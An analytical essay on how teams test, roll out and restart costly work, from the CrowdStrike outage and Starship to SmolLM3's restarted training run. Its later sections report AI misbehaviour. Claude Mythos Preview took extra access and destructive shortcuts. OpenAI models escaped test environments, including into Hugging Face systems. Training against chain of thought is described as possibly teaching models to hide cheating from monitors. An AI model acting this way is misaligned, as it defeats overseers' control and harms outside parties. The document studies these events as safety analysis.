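CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks from the moment a computer starts. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small update that crashed Windows computers around the world, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines.

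CrowdStrike updated its product in two ways. It put new program code through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The company also sent out frequent files of instructions, which it called configuration data rather than code, telling the existing code what kinds of attack to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that software checked each file before publication, but the company did not release the files in stages.

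The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of instruction with 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare them with. In tests, the 21st field held a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. One of the new instructions sent out on 19 July had a specific requirement in that field. When the program tried to read a 21st value, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the checking software missed the problem because it was also designed to expect 21 values.

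CrowdStrike says it was confident in the update because of a stress test in March, its trust in the checking software, and the success of four earlier instructions of the same type. Four successes would be weak evidence even if each had been a fair test, since a process that fails one time in five will succeed four times in a row about 41% of the time. But these weren't fair tests of the fault that caused the crash, because all four used the wildcard.

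CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to go to these machines, start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

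A staged rollout would probably have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If the first stage had reached 1% of those machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, and releasing the file only within CrowdStrike's own offices first might have been enough to catch the fault. The company has since added canary testing, now releases these files in stages with a waiting period at each one, and lets customers decide when to accept them.

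This case supports a refinement of the caution hypothesis, that developers' caution depends on the harm they expect from a failure. The company released its code in stages because it seemed dangerous, but sent out data files quickly because they seemed routine and customers needed protection from new attacks. A bad file could do as much damage as bad code and was just as hard to undo. Economic models of patching assume that the vendor can deliver the patch, but here the fault disabled the machines that needed it.

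### Faster delivery with AI-written code

AI coding tools have made software changes cheaper to produce, though not necessarily to check. DORA, a research group at Google, runs the largest regular survey of how this affects releases. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals and more than 100 hours of qualitative research.

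Google Cloud's DORA research program measures how quickly teams deliver software changes, which it calls throughput, and how stable their releases are, including how often a release causes a failure that needs immediate repair. In both 2024 and 2025, people who used AI more reported less stable releases, but only in 2025 did they also report higher throughput. Google Cloud suggests that people and teams are learning where AI is most useful, which could explain the faster delivery. They had apparently not yet learned how to keep the extra changes from causing failures.

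The combination could mean that teams test less when changes are easy to make. Suppose a team doubles its releases from ten to twenty a month, and the share that fail rises from 10% to 15%. It now has three failures a month instead of one. If it can roll each one back in ten minutes, it may be right to accept them for twice as many improvements. If each failure corrupts customers' records, the extra improvements aren't worth the damage. The survey measures stability but not the damage from each failure, so its results don't show which case applies.

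It also doesn't show that teams chose to test less. Testing may not have kept up with the amount of new code, or AI may make mistakes that existing tests don't catch. RedMonk, an analyst firm, quotes DORA's estimate that people who use AI more will report both higher code quality and higher instability. Both could be true if the individual pieces of code are good but teams combine and release them too quickly. Or people may overrate code they produced with little effort. These findings compare people who use AI to different degrees, not the same teams before and after they adopted it, and everyone was describing their own work.

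### Starship and the Space Launch System

Software is unusual because developers can often undo a release. Rocket makers can't undo an explosion, but they can treat the loss as part of a cheap cycle if another rocket is ready. SpaceX has developed Starship, its largest rocket, this way. NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), which carries astronauts towards the Moon in the Orion capsule, is far too expensive to develop this way.

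| | Starship | SLS |
|---|---|---|
| Flights of the full rocket to the end of November 2026 | 15 | 2 |
| Failed missions | 5 | None |
| People carried | None | Four, on the second flight |
| Approximate cost of one rocket | $100 million, by outside estimates | $2.2 billion |

The SLS figure comes from NASA's inspector general, who estimated in 2022 that each early mission would cost $4.1 billion once the capsule and ground operations were included. Neither figure covers development, on which both programmes have spent billions. The Starship estimate is rough and the design has changed since, but even if the true cost were three times as high, SpaceX could build seven Starships for the price of one SLS.

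Between 2019 and 2021, SpaceX flew cheap prototypes of Starship's upper stage alone, starting with short tethered hops and working up to altitudes of about 10 kilometres. The full rocket first flew in April 2023 and broke up within minutes. Four more of the first nine flights failed. SpaceX had planned to drop most of these early vehicles in the sea, so it lost little hardware that it would otherwise have kept. The main loss was what it would have learned from the rest of each failed flight.

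People also judge a test differently when they expect losses. On Flight 13 in July 2026, the upper stage reached space and released 20 satellites, but the booster's landing burn appeared to fail and the booster exploded when it hit the Gulf of Mexico. *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (Cameron and Kovac, 2026) still called the flight a success, with a caveat. On Flight 15 in November, giant mechanical arms at the launch site made the first catch of an upper stage returning from space. But the booster had exploded shortly after liftoff, as Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Starship Achieves Historic Midair Catch Despite Booster Explosion* (2026) reports. SpaceX had hoped to catch both stages. The count of five failures therefore leaves out some flights on which SpaceX lost one of the rocket's two stages.

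A failure can also delay the next flight. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that on Flight 12 in May 2026, one of the booster's 33 engines shut down early and others failed to run properly on the way back. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026) reports that the US aviation regulator had to close an investigation before SpaceX could fly again. The next flight came about nine weeks after Flight 12, but the gap before the following flight was even longer, so the investigation may not have added much to the time SpaceX needed to prepare another rocket.

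In January and March 2025, debris from two failed Starship flights fell near the Caribbean, and airliners had to divert or wait. A company willing to lose its own vehicles may still impose risks on people who never agreed to them, which is why the regulator, and not just SpaceX, decides when the next flight can go ahead.

NASA did much more of its testing on the ground. Before the first SLS flight, engineers fastened the core stage that would fly to a stand and fired its engines. In January 2021 the engines shut down after about a minute of a planned eight, and NASA repeated the whole test two months later. The rocket then flew successfully on its first flight, without a crew, in November 2022. The caution hypothesis predicts this heavy ground testing, and the successful flight is evidence that such testing can work, though the engines and boosters came from designs that NASA had flown for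 decades on the Space Shuttle.

NASA's next decision fits the commitment hypothesis. The Orion capsule's heat shield unexpectedly lost pieces of charred material on that first flight, and a similar shield was already attached to the capsule for the second. After a long investigation, NASA decided in December 2024 to keep that shield and alter the capsule's path through the atmosphere to change how the shield heated up. Replacing the shield would have delayed the flight further. The second flight took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026 and returned them safely.

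The decision may have been sound. NASA had studied the cause, and changing the return path could have been a better fix than a new shield, even if a new one had been quick to make. The safe return doesn't prove the decision was sound, because risky decisions usually turn out well. If NASA had been able to fly another uncrewed capsule a few months later, as SpaceX can with Starship, it could have tested the new path before risking a crew.

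SpaceX's willingness to lose individual Starships can obscure its commitment to the programme, which it has continued through five failures. Cheap vehicles make it easier to persist, because SpaceX can afford another attempt and no single explosion costs enough to force anyone to ask whether the whole design is wrong. The 15 flights so far suggest that SpaceX was right to continue.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of cost, because SpaceX and NASA differ in other ways. SpaceX is a company that wants a cheap reusable rocket, partly to launch its own satellites. NASA is a government agency, and Congress told it to build SLS using existing contracts and Shuttle technology where it could. A public explosion would have threatened NASA's budget in a way that SpaceX's failures have not threatened SpaceX. The difference in cost was also partly a choice, since SpaceX set out to build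 rockets quickly and cheaply so that it could afford to lose them. As with Firefox, how the team wanted to work helped determine the cost of a cycle.

### When people are on board

When a rocket carries a crew, a failure can kill people, which matters more than the price of the rocket, so nobody can plan to lose the vehicle. NASA has chosen Starship as one of the craft that will land astronauts on the Moon, and has required SpaceX to land one there without a crew first. Cheap test flights are then useful mainly for what engineers learn from them before anyone boards.

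More test flights reveal more about a rocket's reliability. A rocket with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would get through a single test 90% of the time, so one uncrewed success is weak evidence that a rocket is safe. The same rocket would get through 15 flights in a row only about 21% of the time. NASA put astronauts on the second SLS flight and had to rely on ground tests, analysis and the history of the older hardware for the rest of its confidence. Orion also has an escape system that can pull the crew away from a failing rocket.

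But SpaceX changes Starship between flights, so 15 flights are not 15 tests of the same rocket. The version that first flew in May 2026 had new engines and control systems, and it has flown four times. A rocket with a one-in-ten chance of failing on any given flight would survive four flights about 66% of the time. Each improvement also makes some of the earlier evidence less relevant. To learn how reliable the rocket is, SpaceX will have to stop changing it for a while before putting people on board, which means giving up some of the advantage of cheap cycles.

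## Training runs: rehearsal beforehand and faults found midway

A team training a large AI model can often afford only one full-size attempt. Like NASA with SLS, it does most of its testing beforehand on something cheaper, using small models and short runs. These rehearsals help the team choose between designs, but they are less useful for exposing a fault that every rehearsal shares or one that appears only at full size. If the team discovers such a fault partway through the full-size run, it has to decide whether to start again.

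### Testing one change at a time

The basic rehearsal is an ablation, a small training experiment that changes one thing and compares the result with an unchanged baseline. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face mostly used a model with 1 billion parameters (weights), trained on 45 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each experiment took about a day and a half on eight H100 chips, or 288 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). The final run took 276,480 GPU-hours, about a thousand times as many.

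The Hugging Face team began with a published design and tested one change at a time. If a change helped, it became part of the baseline for the next test. The team tests even library upgrades and two-line edits this way, because a small bug can spoil every later comparison.

Teams need these experiments because intuition is a poor guide to what will work. Scientific papers can make small models worse, perhaps because they are so specialised, even though they look like excellent training text. Published advice can also fail. Researchers had recommended making a quarter of the training text computer code, but when Hugging Face tried this, its model did worse on English tests, and the company settled on 10%.

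Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3, using 115,200 GPU-hours, or an average of at most about 1,150 each. Thomke and Bell's square-root formula gives only about 15 tests of that size, even if all the computing for the final run was at risk. The formula counts only the savings from avoiding waste, so most of the experiments were probably a search for a better model. Using a lot of computing for rehearsal is therefore weak evidence of caution.

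### Predicting a large run from small ones

Engineers follow a training run mainly through its loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted a curve to the small runs:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is the amount of computing, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing the company used. Engineers can estimate a, b and c from small runs, then calculate the loss to expect from the large one. They can also use the prediction to spot faults, since a run whose loss drifts above the curve probably has something wrong with it.

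But a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model. Wikipedia is easier to predict than ordinary web pages, so training on it lowers the loss without necessarily making the model more capable. Hugging Face therefore also scored its small models on questions about science, common sense and general knowledge.

As the final run gets more expensive, a team has more reason to rehearse, but its rehearsals become less realistic. Hugging Face could train SmolLM3 at its full size of 3 billion parameters in some ablations, though on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. The Chinese company Moonshot could not do the same for all its tests of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. It ran some ablations on a model with 3 billion parameters that used half a billion per token.

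Hugging Face's team rules out any change that hurts a small model, but wants a longer test before trusting one that helps. Where it can, the team also tests mixtures of training text at the final model's size, because a small model may struggle with many languages, while a larger one can learn them without getting worse at anything else.

Settings can also fail to carry over from small runs to larger ones. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026) describes training runs at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. One optimiser, a method for adjusting the weights after each batch of text, did better than the standard method with small batches but worse with batches eight times as large, at least until someone retuned it. Foreman advises teams to tune at the batch size and number of machines they will actually use.

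He also recommends a short test of different learning rates, which control how much each step changes the weights. A few hundred steps can reveal a rate that would ruin a full-scale run. But when Argonne used this test to prepare an 80-billion-parameter model, every rate chosen this way failed within roughly the first dozen steps of training. The optimiser that had looked safest failed first, at step 5. Another reached step 14, after using about 6,100 node-hours, equivalent to 12 hours on 512 machines.

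Three optimisers failed in much the same way, so Foreman blames the limited precision of the arithmetic at that model's size rather than badly chosen settings. He found a stable setup with a slower start and a cap on the size of each adjustment, but his August 2026 summary still listed the 80-billion-parameter run as a failure.

### How much computing goes to experiments

In the latest estimates of how companies divide their computing, by Denain and Wu, final runs took from about a tenth of research spending at OpenAI in 2024 to just under a quarter at MiniMax. The spending totals for the two Chinese companies they studied come from stock-market filings, which show $216 million at Z.ai and $141 million at MiniMax over a year. They estimated the cost of the released models from the amount of calculation each one needed, assuming a chip rents for about $1.50 to $3 an hour.

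These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, either between jobs or while engineers look for bugs.

At SmolLM3's scale, the proportions were almost reversed. The final run used 63% of the project's GPU-hours, ablations used 26%, and debugging and a restart used the other 11%. But SmolLM3 was a single project that reused much of an earlier recipe. The company figures also cover models that were never released and research not tied to a particular model, so they can't show how much rehearsal went into any one run.

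OpenAI's figure is also nearly two years old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* still relies on it and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, including computing to serve customers. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the share for final runs has stayed the same.

### Last checks and saved copies

Before a run starts, engineers also check the tools they will use to judge it. Hugging Face checks that its tests reproduce the published scores of existing models. The Argonne team copies updates from an outside software library into its own version, and did so 46 times in seven weeks. After each update, it runs 50 training steps and compares the loss, the size of the adjustments and the memory used with a saved record. If anything differs, the team finds out why before it accepts the update.

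Machines will break down however careful the team is. Foreman calculates that a job using 16,000 machines, each holding several chips, will have about 44 failures a day if each machine fails about once a year. Meta had 419 failures in 54 days when it trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, but it recovered from 99% of them automatically by returning to a checkpoint.

How often to save a checkpoint is a small version of the testing problem. If saving takes time s, failures come every M on average, and the team saves at intervals of T, the share of time lost is:

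s/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to failures, which averages half an interval per failure. The total is lowest at T = √(2sM), another square-root rule. Argonne's 20-billion-parameter model takes about 24 seconds to save. With a failure every three hours, the best interval is 12 minutes, and the team loses about 7% of its time. Saving in the background cuts the interruption to about 5 seconds, which lowers the loss to about 3%.

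Checkpoints therefore keep the losses from most breakdowns small. They don't help with a fault that was there from the first step, because every saved copy contains it.

### What went wrong with SmolLM3

SmolLM3's training run had a fault of this kind. Hugging Face planned to train the model on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100 chips for almost a month. Its rehearsals had gone well, but training slowed sharply within hours of starting.

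The engineers first traced the slowdown to storage. The full training text took up 24 terabytes, far more than the samples used in the ablations, and the shared storage system kept moving parts of it elsewhere to make room. The engineers copied the text onto each machine's own disks and kept a spare machine loaded with a copy in case one failed.

Smaller slowdowns continued. The team could reproduce them on any single machine, so faulty hardware was not the cause. When it shortened the planned run from about 3 million steps to 32,000, the slowdowns shrank. The software that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps. Hugging Face had never used this software for a large run, so it went back to the kind it had used for SmolLM2, the previous model.

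The replacement software solved the slowdown but made the loss noisier. It read long documents in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. The engineers could have rewritten the software, but their reserved time on the machines was running out, so they shuffled the text in advance, which took about an hour.

Training then ran smoothly for two days. But at about 1 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was scoring worse than SmolLM2 had at the same stage, even though SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion parameters. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, so Hugging Face noticed the gap only because it had kept SmolLM2's intermediate checkpoints and compared SmolLM3 with them during training.

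The team had tested the changes to the design and the training text, which left few possible causes. One was tensor parallelism, a way of splitting each layer of a model between chips. SmolLM2 had fitted on one chip, but SmolLM3 needed two. To check whether the split was at fault, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's design and text, once with the split and once without. The split version did worse throughout.

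They then found the bug by comparing the weights. A model starts with random weights, which the software generates from a number called a seed. Both chips had the same seed, so the two halves of each split layer started with related weights instead of independent ones. Once each chip had its own seed, the two versions matched. Hugging Face fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap. After further checks at 3 billion parameters, it restarted SmolLM3 from the beginning.

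The ablations probably missed this bug because the 3-billion-parameter tests all used the same split. An ablation compares two models, so a fault that harms both can leave the comparison looking normal.

The faulty text-feeding software and the faulty split were both changes from SmolLM2 that the team had not tested properly, despite its rule. Testing either would have taken little compute, since one fault appeared on a single machine and the other in a smaller model. The team had been careful about the changes it expected to affect the model's quality, but hadn't thought to check the training software in the same way.

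### Applying the restart rule

A team should restart a run when doing so would add more to the finished model's value than it would cost to redo the discarded work. Training SmolLM3 on its first trillion tokens took just under three days and about 25,000 GPU-hours, or $50,000 at $2 an hour.

Hugging Face expected the faulty model to end up about as good as SmolLM2 while taking almost twice as much computing to train. One way to estimate the waste is to value a model by the computing needed to train an equally good one. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 57% as much computing as training a 3-billion-parameter model on the same text. By that measure, the fault would have wasted the other 43%, or about 120,000 GPU-hours. Restarting was clearly right, even counting all 46,080 GPU-hours that Hugging Face recorded for the reset and debugging.

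The result changes if the team discovers the fault at 9 trillion tokens:

| | Found at 1 trillion tokens | Found at 9 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to redo | 25,000 GPU-hours | 226,000 GPU-hours |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $50,000 | $452,000 |
| Extra training time | 3 days | 25 days |
| Value recovered by restarting | 120,000 GPU-hours | 120,000 GPU-hours |
| Better choice | Restart | Carry on |

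On these figures, the team should restart if it finds the fault before about 4.8 trillion tokens and otherwise carry on. The cutoff would be earlier if the figures included the cost of delay.

But the table assumes that a second model as good as SmolLM2 would be worth its training cost, and Hugging Face already had SmolLM2. If the faulty model was worth nothing, finishing it would waste the remaining 50,000 GPU-hours. Restarting would cost as much as the first run, but the team presumably thought a sound model was worth at least that much when it launched that run. It should then restart even at 9 trillion tokens, or abandon the project if it no longer wanted the model. Finding the fault late is a good reason to accept a somewhat worse model, but not to finish one that nobody needs. A team that finished it because the run was already four fifths complete would be escalating its commitment.

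Hugging Face found the fault with only a tenth of the run complete, so its restart is weak evidence of what it would have done had it found the fault later. Even a team reluctant to waste money might have written off $50,000.

### When to repair a run instead

Hugging Face says the choice between restarting and repairing depends on how serious the problem is and what caused it. The seed fault justified a restart because the model had begun badly and its performance seemed likely to level off too low. Many other problems can be repaired midway. The most common are loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that sometimes fade by themselves. If a spike doesn't fade, engineers often return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the text that triggered it.

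Developers can also correct a weakness by changing the remaining training data. When SmolLM2 fell behind its targets in mathematics and coding, Hugging Face built new datasets and added them during the run. Late additions can work well because the text used at the end of training strongly influences a model's behavior.

For mechanical faults, Foreman asks whether trying again would produce the same failure. If one machine has broken, the team can replace it and continue, but if the cause is a mistake in the settings or a corrupted file, another attempt will fail too. He considers silent faults the most dangerous because they produce no error message and the loss still looks normal.

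Argonne leaves some of these decisions to software. One Friday evening in May 2026, a run stopped making progress without an error message. After 30 minutes without progress, a monitoring program ended the job, replaced a machine and restarted the run, with nobody present. As with automatic limits in a software rollout, the engineers had chosen the rule in advance, before they could become attached to a stalled run.

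### The training fault in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of fault in 2026, which could make a model harder to supervise without hurting its performance. Models like Claude write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that the model will cheat. If the reward in reinforcement learning depends on this reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still cheat.

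In a December 2025 update to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said it had continued to avoid training on the chain of thought. But its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected tasks that involved graphical software interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

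Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview. In a test where the model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing, its success rate in cases with long reasoning rose from about 0% to 3.8%. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets, but a more capable model might have improved at this anyway.

Anthropic disclosed the fault but kept the affected training in the finished model, which it released to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. It judged that this and other errors in its processes posed no significant safety risk at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. It also had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully explains how the model reaches an answer, so its safety assessment did not rely heavily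 on that reasoning being trustworthy.

Anthropic did change the training in response to other problems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on 24 February. During this use, the model sometimes gave itself extra access or took destructive shortcuts to finish a task. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, and designed them to differ from its safety tests so that the model wouldn't just learn to pass the tests. Making this repair midway let the company keep the training it had already done.

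Removing the effects of the exposed reasoning would have been harder. Anthropic couldn't just delete the affected 8% of episodes, because later training had built on the weights they changed. It would have had to return to a checkpoint from before the first affected episode and repeat the reinforcement learning from there, though not the longer stage of training that came before it. Even then, the new model might still have been affected, since Mythos Preview also learned from the transcripts of earlier models.

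The available evidence doesn't show a sunk-cost effect. If the harm was small and repeating the training was expensive, the restart rule favours carrying on. A company unwilling to waste its earlier spending would also have carried on, so we can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is right. We would also need to know what repeating the reinforcement learning would have cost, and whether Anthropic would have done it if it had been cheap.

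### What it would have cost to prevent the fault

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for letting this happen more than once. It points to an earlier, separate error that exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding it. More broadly, a company that can't be sure training went as planned may misinterpret the results of its safety tests.

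Redwood Research estimates, in what it calls wild speculation about Anthropic's internal work, that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours. It estimates that a process for catching such errors fairly reliably before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

The first estimate is plausible. Redwood Research suggests checking 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code receives. If 8% of all examples contained the model's reasoning, the chance of missing every one would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. Testing whether the reward changes when only the reasoning is changed could help catch that one.

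Even at $10,000 a week, two weeks of an engineer's time would cost $20,000. If repeating the reinforcement learning would cost $10 million, the work would pay for itself by preventing one such repeat in 500 projects. Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the missing check. The better explanation, from Redwood Research, is that keeping the reasoning trustworthy wasn't among Anthropic's top priorities. Redwood adds that Anthropic probably takes more care over parts of its safety plan that matter more to it.

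This weakens the simplest form of the caution hypothesis. An expensive run gives a team reason to check for faults that would make it regret the run. But a model with less trustworthy reasoning can still write excellent code, so a company that tests for poor performance may never notice a fault that only makes the model harder to supervise.

Commenters on *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* disagreed about how much harm the error did. One argued that the reward for a task with a checkable answer would depend on the answer, so exposing the reasoning would make no difference. Others replied that another AI model may help set the reward, and would naturally mark down reasoning that mentioned cheating. Anthropic reported that such models received the reasoning in some cases, which supports the reply.

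The comments also report that the error affected 7.8% of episodes for Opus 4.7 but far fewer for Opus 4.8, with no significant change in the secret-task results or in tests of how well a monitor can follow the reasoning. But Opus 4.8 was less able to control what it wrote in its reasoning than other recent Claude models, as one would expect if the exposure had mattered. The two models differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the error. Ryan, a researcher at Redwood Research, suspects that ordinary training has done more than these accidents to make Claude's reasoning less revealing. If he is right, repeating Mythos Preview's training without the error would have gained Anthropic little.

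Opus 4.7 could help show Anthropic's motives, but it is unclear whether the company found the error before or after that model's reinforcement learning began. If it found the error before, it had no past spending to protect and should have fixed the code first. If it found the error afterwards, it faced much the same choice as with Mythos Preview.

### Large runs that companies gave up on

AI companies sometimes write off large runs. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and that staff doubted it was sufficiently better than earlier models. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model on its data but held it back because it performed poorly in internal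 tests, and that the teams working on it had since stopped running new tests.

Meta said Behemoth used 288 billion parameters for each token and was being trained on more than 30 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the run would need roughly 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. At the speed Meta gave for its chips, that is about 37 million GPU-hours, or $75 million at $2 an hour. This estimate excludes staff, experiments and failed attempts.

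Meta didn't release Behemoth, even though most of the computing was already done and people are often most reluctant to abandon a project when it is nearly finished. Past spending therefore probably didn't decide the matter. Meta could absorb the loss, since it planned to spend more than $60 billion on data centres and other capital projects that year, and a disappointing release might have hurt its reputation. The spending also wasn't entirely wasted, because Meta had used Behemoth to help train smaller Llama 4 models that it did release.

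Meta had also just put new people in charge of its AI work. That fits Guenzel's evidence that past spending matters less under a successor, though new leaders may also cancel a sound project because they prefer their own.

In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for a model code-named Orion, and that each had fallen short of what researchers hoped for. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Less than two months later, it announced that it would stop offering the model to software developers that July, because the newer GPT-4.1 performed similarly or better on many tasks at a much lower price. Training GPT-4.5 had been very expensive and that money was already spent, but OpenAI could still avoid the high cost of running the model.

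These cases show that companies sometimes drop a model despite having invested heavily in it, but not how often a large investment leads them to keep one. Behemoth and Orion attracted attention because so much had gone into them, and journalists had sources willing to talk. Denain and Wu count models that companies trained but never released as part of the spending outside final runs, but can't say how much those models cost.

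### The failures that labs don't publish

Hugging Face warns that technical reports usually present only what worked and make each decision look obvious in hindsight. The most detailed accounts of failure come from Hugging Face, which promotes open models, and from Argonne, a public laboratory. Companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars have more to lose by publishing their failures.

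This silence could lead outsiders to underestimate how often AI companies abandon runs, if the companies hide them, or how often they carry on despite faults, if they release the models without repairing them. A restart is easiest to publish when it ends in a successful model, as SmolLM3's did.

Some faults will be missing from the record because nobody found them. SmolLM3 kept improving despite its bad start, so a team without an earlier model to compare it with might have finished the run and released the result without knowing anything was wrong.

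A log written during a run should be better evidence than a report written afterwards, because it records decisions before anyone knows how they turned out. Meta published one in 2022 for OPT-175B, a model it trained on about 1,000 chips. Foreman, citing that log, reports that engineers had to restart the training by hand 35 times in two months.

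## Stopping training for safety: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 because the model was performing badly. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted work on its most capable models at least three times because they had done things nobody had authorised.

### What OpenAI stopped

The first of these pauses involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that, during limited use by staff, the model got around restrictions in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI then withdrew staff access to the model.

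OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added monitoring. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. By 20 July some staff had been using the model again for several weeks.

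The replay was fairly weak evidence of safety. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the same kinds of failure, and a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. But only a few people regained access to the model, and the company could withdraw it again.

Also in July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into systems belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way of running code, then decided job by job what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring. *OpenAI pauses training a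 second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of this pause to late July.

On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have "critical" hacking ability, the top level on the company's scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required this, because a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

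By 18 August the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It first wanted more evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Some Astra training continued under stricter security. Many other jobs involving Astra or hacking had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, and safety research got priority. OpenAI had not said when the largest run would go ahead, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

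On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that this time OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running normally. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap that allowed the access was closed and had done more adversarial testing.

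The pause lasted until 1 October. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says OpenAI used the time to investigate the cause and add blocks in two independent layers. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with training now cut off from the internet.

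### How quickly OpenAI could stop

In September the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reports, and nobody halted the run by hand until two and a half hours later.

OpenAI had announced a stricter rule in August. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If the September alert was of that kind, they missed the deadline by about two hours. A technical failure may explain the delay better than reluctance to interrupt the run, but the delay shows that a company can fail to do what its published rule requires.

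Kahn takes the September escape as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient. That is fair about containment, but detection had improved a great deal. According to 日本時事新聞, staff began treating trouble on an internal service as a security incident on July 5, and Kahn writes that OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only on July 20. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher did not include a way to stop it.

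### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. It said monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covers. OpenAI requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

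If computing were all OpenAI could lose, monitoring would justify this expense only if it saved more than a fifth of the computing it covered, for example by catching a fault before it spoiled a run. Savings that large seem unlikely, so OpenAI is probably also counting losses such as stolen data, lawsuits and damage to other companies. Part of the 20% may also improve the models, since catching a model cheating at its tasks helps engineers train it to do them properly.

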